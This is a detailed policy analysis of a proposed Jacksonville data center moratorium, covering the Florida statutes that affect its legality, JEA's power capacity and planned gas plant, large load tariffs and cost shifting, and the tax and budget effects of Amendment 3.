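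In Santa Rosa County, in the Panhandle, Commissioner Kerry Smith relied on SB 484 when he proposed a 12-month pause. He warned colleagues who wanted a permanent ban that it would be "easily defeated" in court and urged them to go one year at a time, according to WUWF's *Santa Rosa to develop a 12-month moratorium on data centers* (2026). A short pause is easier to defend under ordinary zoning law, because a court can see it as a planning tool. Under SB 180, however, the length makes no difference, because a one-year pause and a permanent ban are both more restrictive than the rules they replace.

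The number of counties with pauses is weak evidence that the pauses are legal. Someone has to sue before a judge will rule, and a developer with no project in a county has little reason to spend money on a lawsuit there.

### Whether the bill would survive a challenge

The best argument for the bill combines the two statutes. The ban on moratoriums in the year after a hurricane covers "any property", while the moratorium ban in the statewide freeze covers "any property damaged by such hurricanes", so lawmakers presumably meant the freeze to leave other moratoriums alone. If the ban on burdensome procedures already covered all moratoriums, the separate ban for damaged property would be pointless. In SB 484, a later and more specific law, lawmakers said they wanted local governments to address data centers through their plans and regulations, which a city can't do if it may not adopt any new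 restriction.

This argument is respectable but has weaknesses. Statutes often contain overlapping bans, and a judge could decide that lawmakers mentioned damaged property only because it mattered most to them. Courts are also reluctant to find that a new law has partly repealed an old one unless the legislature makes that clear. Lawmakers could have exempted data centers from SB 180 in a single sentence but did not. They also let SB 840 die on the same day the Senate gave SB 484 final approval, although a failed bill is poor evidence of what a legislature meant by a different one.

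The case against the bill is that it would make the review of certain applications more burdensome before October 1, 2027, which SB 180 forbids. Law firms that advise developers have read this ban broadly. Mondaq's *How Florida's 2025 Emergencies Law Sped Up Hotel Approval On Miami Beach*, an analysis by Holland & Knight, concludes that it applies to both the substance of local rules and procedures. These firms' clients benefit from a broad reading, but the two trial judges also read the law broadly.

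For sites under 50 MW, the case against the bill is much stronger than the case for it, because SB 484 gives the city little help. For sites of 50 MW or more, a judge could reasonably rule either way. JEA says it can't supply a hyperscale data center, so the projects most likely to get power soon are smaller ones. Many of those would be under 50 MW, where the city's legal position is weakest, which is awkward for the bill's sponsors.

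The council could reduce the risk by raising the threshold to 50 MW, but the moratorium would then leave out projects of 15 to 50 MW. It could instead write separate provisions for sites of 15 to 50 MW and for larger sites, with a clause that keeps one in force if a court strikes down the other. With a single 15 MW threshold, a judge who objected only to the lower range would have to rewrite the ordinance to save the rest, which judges usually won't do.

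A lawsuit could also block the pause long before a final ruling. Under the statewide freeze, any resident or business owner in the city may sue. If their complaint shows a violation, they are entitled to a preliminary injunction, which suspends the measure while the case continues. If they win, the city pays their reasonable attorney fees.

The city can avoid those fees by withdrawing or repealing the measure in time. Florida law gives local governments 14 days after a written warning to withdraw a proposed measure. If the measure is already in force, they have 14 days to announce that they intend to repeal it and another 14 to do so. This limits the financial risk of passing a legally doubtful pause, but an ordinary Jacksonville bill takes longer than 28 days, so the council would need a faster procedure for the repeal.

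Even a successful pause would leave the city little time to adopt stricter permanent rules before it ended. If the pause ran from January 2027 to January 2028, the state's freeze on stricter local rules would cover about the first nine months. Permanent rules adopted during the freeze would face the same objection as the pause itself, and the law forbids a city even to propose them. The safest course would be for planners to do their research during the freeze and for the council to take up the rules in October 2027, about three months before the pause ended. SB 484 requires a state study of large data centers by July 1, 2027, which would be in time to help, and the study must recommend where to put them.

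Jacksonville's Office of General Counsel has an unusual power to settle the city's own position on SB 180. The office represents the council, the mayor and JEA, and under the city charter its formal legal opinions bind all of them unless a court disagrees. A developer could still sue after such an opinion, but council members would know whether their own lawyers are prepared to defend the moratorium bill.

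### Notice and pending applications

A court can also strike down a moratorium if the city didn't follow the required procedure. A Florida appeals court did so in 1981 because Sanibel had adopted a building moratorium without following the notice rules for zoning ordinances. When a city changes the list of uses that a zoning district allows, state law generally requires two advertised public hearings at least ten days apart, one of them after 5 p.m. on a weekday. The council can't make such a change by emergency ordinance. Santa Rosa's commissioners likewise needed two hearings before their final vote, and the city of Alachua scheduled two readings three weeks apart.

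These steps give developers time to apply before a pause begins. To prevent this, Florida cities sometimes declare "zoning in progress", meaning that staff hold any application that a pending ordinance would block. Hillsborough's deferred November proposal included such a declaration. In *Smith v. City of Clearwater* (1980), an appeals court accepted that a city may refuse a permit because of a pending zoning change, provided officials are actively working on the change and can document it. In Jacksonville, a declaration would also be open to challenge under SB 180, since it would delay the review of applications even before the council had voted.

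A developer who has already started a project may have a vested right to finish it under the old rules. Florida courts recognize this right when a developer has relied in good faith on something the city did, such as issuing a permit, and has spent or committed so much money that a change would be highly unjust. Buying land in the hope that its zoning will stay the same isn't normally enough. Filing a complete application before any change is pending gives a developer a stronger claim than filing afterward, but usually a weaker one than already holding a permit.

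Local governments have handled this risk differently. North Port's commission exempted the project already before it, and DeSoto County, in southwest Florida, exempted rezoning applications for a data center project on more than 800 acres, according to WGCU's *Suncoast Searchlight*. Pinellas Park instead proposed a moratorium that would include projects already in the pipeline, according to Tampa Bay Business & Wealth's *Pinellas Park proposes one-year moratorium on new data centers*. Jacksonville has no known application of 15 MW or more, so it could exempt pending applications with little effect on the moratorium, as long as it set a cutoff date early enough to prevent a rush of new applications.

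### Property rights claims

Landowners without a vested right might still seek compensation under the Bert J. Harris Jr. Private Property Rights Protection Act, a 1995 Florida law. It lets owners claim payment when a government action places an "inordinate burden" on their property, even if the burden is too small to count as a taking under the constitution. Before suing, the owner must send the city an appraisal showing the loss in value, and the city must make a settlement offer.

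The act protects existing uses, vested rights and some future uses, but a future use must be reasonably foreseeable and not speculative. An owner who wanted to build a 300 MW campus would have trouble meeting that test while JEA says it can't supply one. An owner with industrial land, a signed power agreement and a plan for 30 MW would have a better chance.

The act generally excludes temporary effects, but it may cover one that limits development for longer than a year, depending on the circumstances. A pause of exactly one year therefore carries little risk of a payout, but extending it would carry more. Jacksonville thus has reason to be wary of a provision like the one in Alachua's draft, which WUFT reported would let the commission add six months. Permanent rules could cost the city even more if they banned large data centers on land where the zoning code now allows them by right.

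## Whether JEA could supply a very large data center

The argument that Jacksonville has nothing to pause rests largely on JEA's statement that it can't supply a hyperscale data center. JEA's 2026 filings with the Florida Public Service Commission support that statement for the next four years. But they also indicate a large surplus of capacity from 2031, and they don't rule out data centers of 15 to 50 MW, which the bill would also cover.

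### The data centers JEA serves now

According to JEA's *Ten-Year Site Plan Data Request #1* (2026), a set of answers to the commission's staff, five data centers together drew 5.3 MW at the 2025 summer peak. Over the year they used 38.8 gigawatt-hours (GWh), about 0.3 percent of the electricity JEA sold.

Three of the five have confirmed plans to expand. JEA expects the group to draw 26.5 MW by the summer of 2028 and 27.5 MW from 2030. Most of the growth, about 19 MW, comes in 2028, and JEA did not say how much of it each of the three sites would account for. If most of it is at one site, that site would pass the bill's 15 MW threshold, and its owner would need to know whether the exemption for existing data centers covers the expansion.

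JEA counted five data centers in May, but in November it told WOKV's news partner that it serves six. A sixth may have opened in between, although in May JEA expected no new ones in 2026. JEA may also have reclassified an existing customer. In a second set of answers in July, JEA (2026) explained that the five customers had not identified themselves as data centers and that it had classified them using information it collects when a customer asks for service or wants to expand. Either way, one more site under 5 MW makes almost no difference to JEA's capacity.

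JEA reported no confirmed plans for new data centers and included none in its forecast through 2035. But it had received "numerous" inquiries for data centers above 50 MW and said it would have to build more power plants to serve them. The 50 MW threshold is lower than the one in JEA's November statement, which concerned sites of 100 to 500 MW.

### What 100 to 500 MW would add

JEA's demand in 2025 peaked at 2,913 MW on a January morning when the temperature was 29°F. A hyperscale data center running then would have added between 3.4 and 17 percent to that demand. In a later filing, JEA gave a higher peak of 2,980 MW for summer 2025, which would barely change these percentages.

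JEA also needs spare capacity, because power plants break down and the weather can be worse than forecast. It aims for a reserve margin of 15 percent above expected peak demand, so a 500 MW data center, at the top of the range, would need 575 MW of capacity. That is nearly the entire summer capacity of JEA's next gas plant, which is due in 2031 and will be able to produce 582 MW in summer.

The table shows the same calculation for smaller sites. The last column compares the electricity a data center would use if it ran at full draw all year with JEA's 2025 sales of 12,980 GWh.

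| Data center (MW) | Share of 2025 peak | Capacity needed with reserve (MW) | Share of 2025 sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.5% | 17 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 1.7% | 58 | 3.4% |
| 100 | 3.4% | 115 | 6.7% |
| 500 | 17.2% | 575 | 33.7% |

A real data center would use somewhat less energy than this. JEA's five existing sites drew an average of about 83 percent as much power over 2025 as they did at the summer peak. At that rate, a 500 MW site would use about 3,640 GWh a year, or 28 percent of JEA's sales.

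JEA expects its winter peak to grow from 3,011 MW in 2026 to 3,420 MW in 2035. A 500 MW data center would add more demand than all the growth JEA expects over those nine years. Even a 100 MW site would be outside the range JEA plans for, because JEA's high forecast is only 3 percent above its main one, a difference of 96 MW in 2028.

### Buying power until 2031

JEA will be short of capacity even without new data centers. In August, JEA (2026) and the commission's staff agreed on proposed findings, including that the utility's reserve would fall below 15 percent starting in the winter of 2028 unless it added capacity.

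In its need study for the gas plant, JEA (2026) reported 347 MW of demand confirmed since its 2025 forecast, split about evenly between residential and commercial projects. Its contract for 150 MW of solar power from Florida Power & Light (FPL) ends in April 2028. JEA also lost two solar projects in 2025 that together would have supplied about 225 MW, one of them with a 50 MW battery.

JEA plans to cover the gap by buying power from other utilities. It has already raised a long-term purchase from FPL to 280 MW, up from 200 MW, and it plans short-term purchases for particular seasons. The next table lists the short-term purchases and the reserve margin JEA expects after all its purchases. Winter figures cover December of the previous year to March.

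| Year | Forecast winter peak (MW) | Short-term winter purchases (MW) | Short-term summer purchases (MW) | Reserve margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3,102 | 154 | 0 | 18% |
| 2028 | 3,200 | 107 | 91 | 15% |
| 2029 | 3,238 | 22 | 0 | 15% |
| 2030 | 3,279 | 34 | 15 | 15% |
| 2031 | 3,310 | 72 | 0 | 33% |

The margin is 15 percent in three consecutive years because JEA intends to buy just enough to reach its target. JEA would have to buy more to supply any large new customer in those years.

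JEA could try to buy 575 MW for a hyperscale site, but it would have trouble bringing that much power into Jacksonville. Its lines can import 1,228 MW, and most of the power it buys arrives through one FPL substation in the western part of its system. In June 2026 JEA had contracts for 661 MW of firm winter capacity, nearly all of it from outside the city. Another 575 MW would bring imports to about the limit, leaving almost no room to import replacement power if one of JEA's own plants failed. JEA told the commission that extra imports already put its transmission system under "significant stress" and that it could not finish major upgrades by 2031.

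JEA is also selling nuclear power, although it is short of capacity. It has a contract for 206 MW from two reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia. In February its board approved selling up to all 206 MW to two other utilities between 2027 and 2032 and buying 150 MW to replace it, with an option on 50 MW more. The sale had shrunk by July, when JEA described one buyer, Dalton Utilities of Georgia, taking 103 to 123 MW a year from 2028 to 2032.

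If JEA cancelled the sale and still made the replacement purchases, it would have at least 103 MW more than it now plans for. After reserves, that is enough for a medium-sized data center of about 90 MW. The sale therefore doesn't explain why JEA can't serve a hyperscale site.

### The gas plant due in 2031

JEA (2025) announced in August 2025 that its board had unanimously approved a natural gas plant at the former St. Johns River Power Park, where it once burned coal. The board set the cost at $1.57 billion, and JEA repeated that estimate in July 2026. The state commission agreed on August 18 that JEA needs the plant, according to News4JAX's *Florida regulators approve additional power for JEA's $1.57 billion, 675-megawatt natural-gas plant* (2026).

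The plant still needs a site certificate from the state. The timeline in JEA's *Expanding Our Clean Energy Mix* puts the certificate in 2027 and the start of construction in 2028. JEA expects to open the plant in January 2031. It had aimed for 2030 but moved the date when the manufacturer settled its delivery schedule.

The plant will replace most of the output of Northside Unit 3, a 49-year-old gas unit, and help meet the growth in demand that JEA expects from homes and businesses. It is not intended for data centers, according to the forecast JEA used to justify it. But JEA will have more capacity than it needs at first, because a large plant adds capacity all at once while demand grows a little each year.

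JEA projects that without the plant, it would be 72 MW short of its reserve target in the winter of 2031, 222 MW short in 2033 and 802 MW short in 2035. The plant will supply 678 MW in winter, when cold air lets its turbine produce more. That leaves a surplus of about 606 MW in 2031 and 456 MW in 2033, followed by a shortage of 124 MW in 2035. On paper, JEA could serve a 500 MW data center in 2031, but by 2033 it could serve one of only about 400 MW.

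Most of the surplus in 2031, however, comes from Northside Unit 3, a 524 MW unit that JEA will keep as a backup until 2035. It will burn only oil and produce no more than 8 percent of its maximum annual output. The unit can help on the few days when demand is highest, but JEA would have to run its other plants harder to supply a data center through the rest of the year. The surplus disappears when the unit retires. JEA has tentatively planned two more gas turbines for 2035 but hasn't committed to either.

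JEA asked manufacturers for offers on the main equipment for its planned plant in September 2024, more than six years before the plant is due to open. If JEA began the same process in January 2027 for a second plant to serve data centers, that plant would open in about the spring of 2033 on a similar schedule. Conservation is unlikely to free up enough capacity sooner. JEA calculated in its *Petitioner's Prehearing Statement* (2026) that it would need more than 30 times the savings in its current conservation goals for 2031 just to avoid building the plant it has already planned.

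### Data centers of 15 to 50 MW

JEA's statements about capacity concern data centers above 50 MW, and it could probably serve at least one or two smaller ones. A 20 MW data center would need 23 MW of capacity, about the same as the short-term purchase JEA already plans for the winter of 2029. JEA included about 22 MW of expansions at the three existing data centers in its forecast and reported no difficulty. A 50 MW site running all year would use about 438 GWh, slightly less than the 460 GWh by which JEA's 2025 forecast underestimated its system's needs that year.

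Smaller data centers could be difficult to supply if there were many of them. Ten 50 MW sites would need as much capacity as one 500 MW site, and JEA has had at least 50 requests of undisclosed size. A site could also have trouble getting power if the nearest substation or power line is already full, however much JEA can generate. Still, a developer who wanted 30 MW in 2028 would have a reasonable chance of getting it, and projects like this are the ones a one-year pause would be most likely to delay.

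### Interruptible service

A larger data center might get power before 2031 by agreeing to let JEA cut its supply at times. JEA offers an interruptible rate to large commercial and industrial customers, who accept that they may lose power when supplies are short. JEA leaves their demand out when it calculates how much capacity it needs, so it would not need 1.15 MW of capacity for every megawatt an interruptible data center used.

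A large data center might need to shut down for only a small number of hours to avoid raising JEA's peak demand. JEA gave the commission's staff an hour-by-hour forecast for the winter and summer days of highest demand in 2026. On the winter day, demand is forecast to reach 3,008 MW at about 8 a.m. and fall to 1,560 MW by late afternoon. A 500 MW data center could run that day without raising the peak if it shut down for five hours in the morning. On the summer day, it would have to shut down for seven hours. A 100 MW data center would have to shut down for only one hour on the winter day and three on the summer day.

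These figures understate the problem, because JEA can also run short on milder days when some of its plants are shut down for repairs. The data center would also need fuel and power lines for the rest of the year. JEA has little experience with interruptible customers on this scale. Its 2025 forecast put firm demand 114 MW below total demand for the winter of 2026, and interruptible customers presumably account for most of that difference. A 500 MW data center would be more than four times as large as all of them combined.

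Whether a developer would accept these terms depends on what the computers do. A company training an AI model can pause and resume later, though it loses some computing time. A company processing payments or hospital records would need its own generators to keep running. An interruptible contract may therefore just move power generation during an interruption from JEA's plants to the developer's site.

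### Generating power on site

A developer could also avoid JEA's limits by generating its own power. The nearest example is NextNRG's plan for a microgrid in Nassau County. A microgrid is a local network with its own power sources that can run with or without the main grid. According to Jacksonville Today's *Concerns grow over proposed AI data center in Nassau County* (2026), the company announced in September 2025 that it was working on a 200 MW "smart microgrid" on 1,200 acres next to the possible data center site.

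The plan is at an early stage. NextNRG announced only an option to lease the land later, as Jax Daily Record's *Nassau County data center moratorium advances* reported. Commissioner John Martin said social media claims that someone had leased 1,600 acres were "not true". By June the county had no application from the company.

It is also unclear whether the microgrid could run a hyperscale data center. NextNRG's announcement, as the two newspapers reported it, doesn't name the power source. The amount of land suggests solar panels. An older solar farm in western Duval County produces 12 MW on about 100 acres, and newer panels need less space, so 200 MW would fit on 1,200 acres. But 200 MW of solar panels would average only about 50 MW over a year and produce nothing at night. In planning for peak demand, JEA counts a local solar farm at 20 percent of its rating in summer and at zero in winter.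 The data center would also need gas generators, a utility connection or a very large set of batteries.

NextNRG says it did grid connection studies with JEA. The company may have been studying how to sell electricity to JEA rather than buy it, because JEA's electric service area doesn't include Nassau County.

Florida law also limits who can sell electricity to a data center. In *PW Ventures v. Nichols* (1988), a company wanted to build a power plant at an aircraft engine factory and sell the output to the factory's owner. The Florida Supreme Court held that selling electricity to even one customer makes a company a public utility, subject to state regulation. The court reasoned that such companies could otherwise take a utility's largest customers and leave the remaining customers to cover its fixed costs.

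An energy company such as NextNRG therefore can't build a power plant and sell the electricity to a data center next door, as it could in some other states. The data center's owner can generate power for its own use. It may also be able to lease the equipment, if the rent doesn't depend on how much electricity the equipment produces. The state commission accepted that arrangement in 2018 for home solar panels from the company Sunrun, although a lease for a 200 MW plant would get much closer scrutiny. The energy company could also sell its power to the local utility, which would then supply the data center under its own rates.

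A large company that owned both the data center and the generators would avoid this problem but would still face many of JEA's delays, such as waiting for turbines and arranging a gas supply. JEA's plant depends on a new 25-mile pipeline. Solar and steam plants of 75 MW or more also need a state certificate, which is why JEA limits its new solar sites to 74.9 MW. A data center with 500 MW of its own power is therefore unlikely to open in Jacksonville much before 2031, though a smaller one might.

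JEA's lack of capacity would not be an obstacle for a site that never connects to the utility. The city's control over land use would be the main local check on such a project. The moratorium would probably cover such a site, because the reported threshold applies to data centers that use 15 MW or more, regardless of who generates the power.

### What the shortage prevents, and for how long

A hyperscale data center is very unlikely to get full, uninterrupted service from JEA before January 2031. That date could slip again if the gas plant is delayed. From then until about 2035, JEA may be able to supply one hyperscale site, as long as other demand grows no faster than JEA expects.

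A developer could still apply to the city now. Large data centers take years to plan and build, so a company that wanted power in 2031 might well seek rezoning in 2027 or 2028. If the council approved the site under today's rules, the developer could be in a strong position by the time JEA had electricity to sell.

The same dates weaken the argument that a pause would drive away investment. A moratorium from January 2027 to January 2028 would end three years before the gas plant opened, so a hyperscale developer already waiting for JEA's power would lose little from it. The pause would most hurt developers who want 15 to 50 MW soon or who plan to generate their own power.

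JEA is due to prepare its next long-range power plan in 2026 or 2027, possibly during the moratorium. In May it told the commission's staff that it was still assessing how data centers would affect its system. The council could ask JEA to include in the plan one case with a single hyperscale site and another with several sites of 15 to 50 MW. The results would help the council decide how large a data center the permanent rules should allow.

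## Who would pay for the power and what the city would gain

JEA recovers its costs from its customers, so a data center would raise other customers' bills if it paid less than the cost of serving it, and lower them if it paid more.

Utility bills in Jacksonville are already rising without any large data centers. On June 30, JEA's board approved higher electric, water and sewer rates starting October 1. JEA (2026) attributed the increases to operating expenses and the region's growth. They add a little over $8 a month to the average residential customer's bill, according to Action News Jax's *JEA rate hike vote sparks renewed call for more renewable energy production* (2026). Only about $3 of that seems to be for electricity, judging by the sample bills in JEA's *Water, Sewer, and Electric Rates Recommendations & Capacity Fee Discussion* (2026).

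Many customers would struggle with another increase. JEA disconnected water or electric service more than 253,000 times between October 2025 and September 2026, up from about 245,000 in the previous 12 months, Action News Jax reported. The number of households affected is probably lower, because JEA can disconnect the same customer more than once.

### How one customer changes other people's bills

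Some of a utility's costs, such as the debt on its power plants, are fixed. They stay about the same however much electricity people use, while fuel costs rise with every kilowatt-hour.

Suppose a utility sells 10,000 GWh a year and has fixed costs of $800 million. Its customers pay 8 cents per kilowatt-hour toward those costs and 4 cents for fuel. A 100 MW data center then opens and uses 800 GWh a year. It pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour toward fixed costs, or $40 million a year. Large customers usually pay a lower rate because they use less of the local distribution network. The table shows how this could affect a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month. All the figures are illustrative.

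| What happens | Effect on the utility's costs | Change in the household's monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| The utility has spare capacity | Fixed costs rise by $10 million, and the data center pays $40 million | $3.00 lower |
| The utility builds a plant and power lines | Fixed costs rise by $60 million, and the data center pays $40 million | $2.00 higher |
| The extra electricity comes from plants with fuel costs of 6 cents | The average fuel cost rises from 4 to 4.15 cents | $1.48 higher |
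| The utility builds, but the data center never opens or soon leaves | Fixed costs rise by $60 million, and the data center pays nothing | $6.00 higher |

If the utility had spare capacity but had to burn more expensive fuel, both effects would apply, and the household would still save about $1.50 a month.

JEA will have little spare capacity until its planned gas plant opens in 2031, so a large data center would be more likely to raise bills if it arrived before then than if it arrived just afterward.

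### What a 50 MW data center would pay JEA

Under the tariff that JEA (2026) filed with the state commission, customers with a demand of 1 MW or more pay $12.25 a month for each kilowatt of their peak demand and 2.92 cents per kilowatt-hour, plus fuel. At those rates, a 50 MW data center running at full draw all year would pay roughly $20 million before fuel and taxes, or about $17 million if it connected directly to JEA's highest-voltage lines and qualified for the discount.

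JEA would need about 58 MW of capacity, including reserves, to serve a 50 MW data center. That capacity would cost roughly $133 million at the planned gas plant's cost per megawatt. Paying this off over 30 years at 5 percent interest would take about $9 million a year, leaving at least $8 million for power lines, maintenance and other costs. A data center that stayed and used its full capacity would therefore probably cover the cost of serving it, although JEA would have to buy the power elsewhere until 2031, possibly at a higher price.

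JEA's cost study also suggests that large customers help cover the cost of serving households. Under the new rates, large-demand customers as a group pay about 115 percent of the costs that JEA assigns to them, while residential customers pay 93 percent. But this comparison uses the average cost of the whole system, including plants JEA built long ago. A data center that needs a new plant could cost more to serve than existing large customers do.

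The larger a data center is, the longer JEA could be left with unused capacity if it closed. JEA expects its winter peak demand to grow by about 45 MW a year, so growth elsewhere would take up the capacity of a closed 50 MW data center in a little over a year. For a 500 MW data center, that would take about 11 years, and other customers would have to cover the cost of the unused capacity in the meantime unless the contract prevented it.

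### The state's large load tariff

SB 484 is meant to prevent such cost shifting through a large load tariff, a set of rates and contract terms for customers of 50 MW or more. The tariff must "reasonably ensure" that each of these customers pays its full cost of service, including the cost of connecting it and of any extra generation and transmission. Other customers may not bear the risk that a large customer fails to pay.

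The law leaves the method to the utilities and the Florida Public Service Commission. According to the Florida Legislature's text, the commission may approve terms such as financial guarantees, minimum contract periods, early termination fees and "take-or-pay" charges, which a customer owes for reserved capacity even if it doesn't use it. A customer can't divide one site into several smaller connections to stay under 50 MW. Utilities had to file their tariffs by October 1, 2026.

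FPL told the commission that its existing rates were sufficient. They require a 20-year contract and an exit fee, and the customer must pay for all the new generation its project needs, according to WUSF's *FPL tells regulators rate structure complies with data center law* (2026). The customer must also build its own substation and pay in advance for other new equipment. As of early October, the commission had not reviewed the filing.

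FPL's president, Scott Bores, said that data centers should pay for the plants they need because the company would not otherwise build them (Washington County News, *As data centers eye Florida, FPL says customers won't foot the bill*, 2026). A group representing data center developers objected to this approach in 2025, arguing that FPL's proposed rates threatened economic development (Ritchie, *FPL tells state regulators it 'welcomes' data centers*, 2025). By then, FPL had received inquiries from more than 50 potential large customers, for about 21,000 MW in total, so the proposal had not ended developers' interest.

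Duke Energy Florida wanted to rely mainly on its existing rates, with added contract protections. Duke said its shareholders would pay if a data center could not, but consumer advocates warned of much higher residential bills, according to Meszaros (2026), in *Florida regulators will decide if Duke Energy's data center tariff protects residents*. Walt Trierweiler, who represents utility customers as the state's public counsel, told the commission that the proposal "doesn't attempt to comply with the most basic provisions" of the law (DiGangi, 2026, in *Duke Energy Florida asks to punt on rate for large load customers*).

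The commission rejected Duke's proposal because it found that Duke had left out some customers the law covers and had not shown that its terms would make each large customer pay its full cost, according to WUSF's *Regulators reject Duke’s data center rate structure* (2026). Duke must file again. The decision suggests that the commission wants utilities to provide evidence that a tariff will work.

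### Whether the tariff rule applies to JEA

SB 484's tariff rules almost certainly do not apply to JEA. They cover each "public utility", as an older section of state law defines the term. That definition excludes "a municipality or any agency thereof", according to the Florida Legislature's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025). JEA has its own board, but it is part of Jacksonville's consolidated government. The older section also defines a broader term, "electric utility", which includes city-owned utilities, but lawmakers did not use it in the tariff rules.

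SB 484 has an exception for city-owned utilities such as JEA, so an opponent of the moratorium can't rely on the law to protect JEA's customers. The governor's summary could easily mislead residents about this, because it states that the law prohibits "utilities" from passing data center costs on to residential and small business customers and doesn't mention the exception. Florida Public Power's *Governor Ron DeSantis Signs Law to Protect Floridians from Subsidizing Data Centers* reproduced the summary.

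The commission has some authority over JEA because it oversees how city-owned utilities divide their charges among types of customer. But that oversight is much weaker than a requirement to file a large load tariff and prove it works, so the main protection for JEA's customers has to come from JEA's board.

### JEA's own terms

JEA's tariff index lists no rate specifically for data centers. A new data center could fall under the ordinary large-demand rate, which has few of the protections in FPL's large load rates.

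| Term | FPL's large load rates | JEA's ordinary large-demand rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum contract | 20 years | None stated |
| Fee for leaving early | Yes | None stated |
| New power plants | The customer pays the full cost | No separate charge |
| Minimum bill | Covers the capacity the customer reserved | $1,000 a month plus a demand charge, which a contract can set a minimum for |

JEA may also require a deposit or a bond. It could write stricter terms into a data center's contract, since the rate allows for a minimum demand and special charges, but residents would depend on what JEA negotiated each time. The index lists a rider for extra-large customers and two for economic development. Utilities commonly use economic development riders to offer new businesses a discount. Giving one to a data center could make it harder for JEA to recover its costs.

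It is unclear whether JEA's board is preparing a large load tariff, but it would have many existing tariffs to draw on. NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariffs and Rate Design Across the U.S* (2026) describes a database of 65 such tariffs and service rules, including some from publicly owned utilities. Central, which supplies South Carolina's electric cooperatives, adopted a rate with cash deposits and monthly minimums, according to Who's On The Move's *Central adopts new rate for data centers, other major power users*.

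The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, is a less reassuring example. In August its board approved a rate about 10 percent higher for data centers, plus a charge for loads above 5 MW. It did not publish the calculations behind the rate, according to WKMS's *Will utility bills rise from data centers?* (2026). Without those calculations, customers can't tell whether the higher rate for data centers covers the cost of serving them.

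JEA could also choose a threshold below the state's 50 MW. If it copied SB 484, data centers of 15 to 50 MW would still pay ordinary rates, even though the proposed moratorium would cover them.

JEA would also have to enforce its terms, which it recently failed to do with other charges. When a business expands and uses much more water, JEA's rules require an additional fee for water and sewer capacity. JEA failed to collect an estimated $55 million of these fees from large commercial customers, and a four-year legal limit means it may never recover most of the money, according to The Jacksonville Focal's *JEA Board Approves Plan to Recover Uncharged Fees from Large Commercial Customers* (2026). Three of JEA's existing data centers plan to expand, so the same problem could arise with them.

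### Whether data centers have raised rates elsewhere

The evidence is mixed. In 2025, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle compared electricity demand and retail prices across US states from 2019 to 2024. States where demand grew faster tended to have smaller price increases, or decreases after adjusting for inflation, which is consistent with new customers sharing fixed costs. However, the comparison covered all growth in demand, not just growth from data centers, and it ended before much of the recent construction.

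Virginia has more data centers than any other state. Its legislature's audit commission reported in December 2024 that data centers were paying their share of costs under the rates at the time. But it also estimated that new power plants and lines to serve future growth could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household's bill from the state's largest utility by 2040.

The clearest evidence of an increase comes from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available when demand is high. Its independent market monitor recalculated the 2025–26 auction without current and expected data centers, and the cost came out $9.3 billion, or 63 percent, lower. These wholesale costs reach household bills at different times and in different amounts.

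Florida has no such auction, and JEA owns most of its power plants, so a single data center could not affect prices in Jacksonville in quite the same way. But these findings fit the illustrative table, where new demand lowers bills if there is spare capacity and raises them if there is not. Until 2031, JEA will be closer to the case without spare capacity.

### Taxes and JEA's payment to the city

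A data center would pay property tax on its land, buildings, and equipment, which can be worth more than the building. At a city tax rate of $11 per $1,000, close to Jacksonville's recent rate, a hypothetical data center with a taxable value of $1 billion would bring the city about $11 million a year. The amount would fall as the servers aged, unless the owner kept replacing them. Jacksonville also sometimes agrees to refund part of a new project's property tax as an incentive.

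Florida exempts some data centers from sales tax on their equipment and electricity. The exemption now applies only to projects whose computers draw 100 MW or more, according to Compute Law Blog's *Florida utility connection and power contracts for AI data centers*. The minimum was 15 MW until lawmakers raised it in 2025. A new data center of 15 to 50 MW would pay the tax, while a hyperscale one could avoid it. The exemption matters less to Jacksonville than to the state, which keeps most of the sales tax.

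The city would also collect tax on the electricity. Florida law lets cities tax electricity purchases at up to 10 percent, not counting most fuel costs. At that rate, the 50 MW data center in the earlier estimate would pay the city up to $2 million a year.

JEA also makes a yearly payment to the city, which it projected at $141.1 million from its electric system in fiscal year 2026 and $102.1 million in 2027, plus about $38 million a year from water and sewer. A data center would increase the payment only if JEA's agreement with the city ties it to electricity sales or revenue, or if they renegotiated the agreement. JEA's customers fund the payment through their bills, so a larger payment would not be free for residents.

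### Jobs

A data center proposed in Fort Meade, a small city in Polk County, is supposed to bring 450 jobs and new tax revenue, according to FOX 13's *Citrus County Commission unanimously approves yearlong freeze*. The report doesn't give the amount of tax revenue or separate permanent jobs from construction jobs.

Even if all 450 jobs were permanent, they would matter far more in Fort Meade than in Jacksonville. Duval County has more than half a million jobs, so the same project would increase employment there by less than 0.1 percent. A site of 15 to 50 MW would probably employ fewer people. Some temporary construction jobs would go to specialized crews from elsewhere. Tax revenue is therefore a better argument for a data center in Jacksonville than jobs are.

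### How Amendment 3 changes the city's interest

Amendment 3, which raises the homestead exemption, makes that revenue more attractive. Sixty-two percent of voters approved it, according to WPTV's *Florida voters approve Amendment 3, bringing major changes to property taxes*. Reports have differed on the 2027 exemption, but WPTV and CBS News' *Florida Amendment 3 is approved, deciding major property tax changes for homeowners* both put it at $150,000. The larger exemption doesn't apply to school taxes.

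City auditors expect the amendment to cost Jacksonville $180 million in the fiscal year starting October 1, 2027. The city already faced a $78 million shortfall that year. If the council protects public safety, debt payments and pensions, it will have to cut nearly $260 million from about $700 million of other spending, according to WOKV's *‘You’re going to notice it’*. The loss grows to $287 million the following year, according to Action News Jax's *Recortes presupuestarios para Jacksonville serían más de lo estimado*.

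The cuts could affect people who already struggle to pay their JEA bills. Council member Reggie Gaffney Jr. proposed an amendment to provide $2.3 million in utility relief, but a committee deferred it because of its cost. Action News Jax reported that he planned to reduce the amount to less than $500,000.

The amendment also changes which kinds of property are most valuable to the city as sources of tax revenue. Homeowners will pay less, and the taxable value of existing commercial property can rise by only 5 percent a year, down from 10 percent, according to FOX 13's *Florida Amendment 3*. A new data center consists largely of buildings and equipment. New commercial buildings still enter the tax rolls at full value, and neither change reduces the tax on business equipment.

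Council President Nick Howland has argued for attracting larger companies that pay tax on their "property, plant and equipment". Data centers fit that description well, though he was not talking about them in particular. Other members would rather cut spending. Rory Diamond wants to start by cutting incentives for downtown development, and Matt Carlucci wants to find the savings within the budget and is wary of new taxes or fees, according to Action News Jax's *Jax city leaders to dig into Amendment 3’s impacts Monday*.

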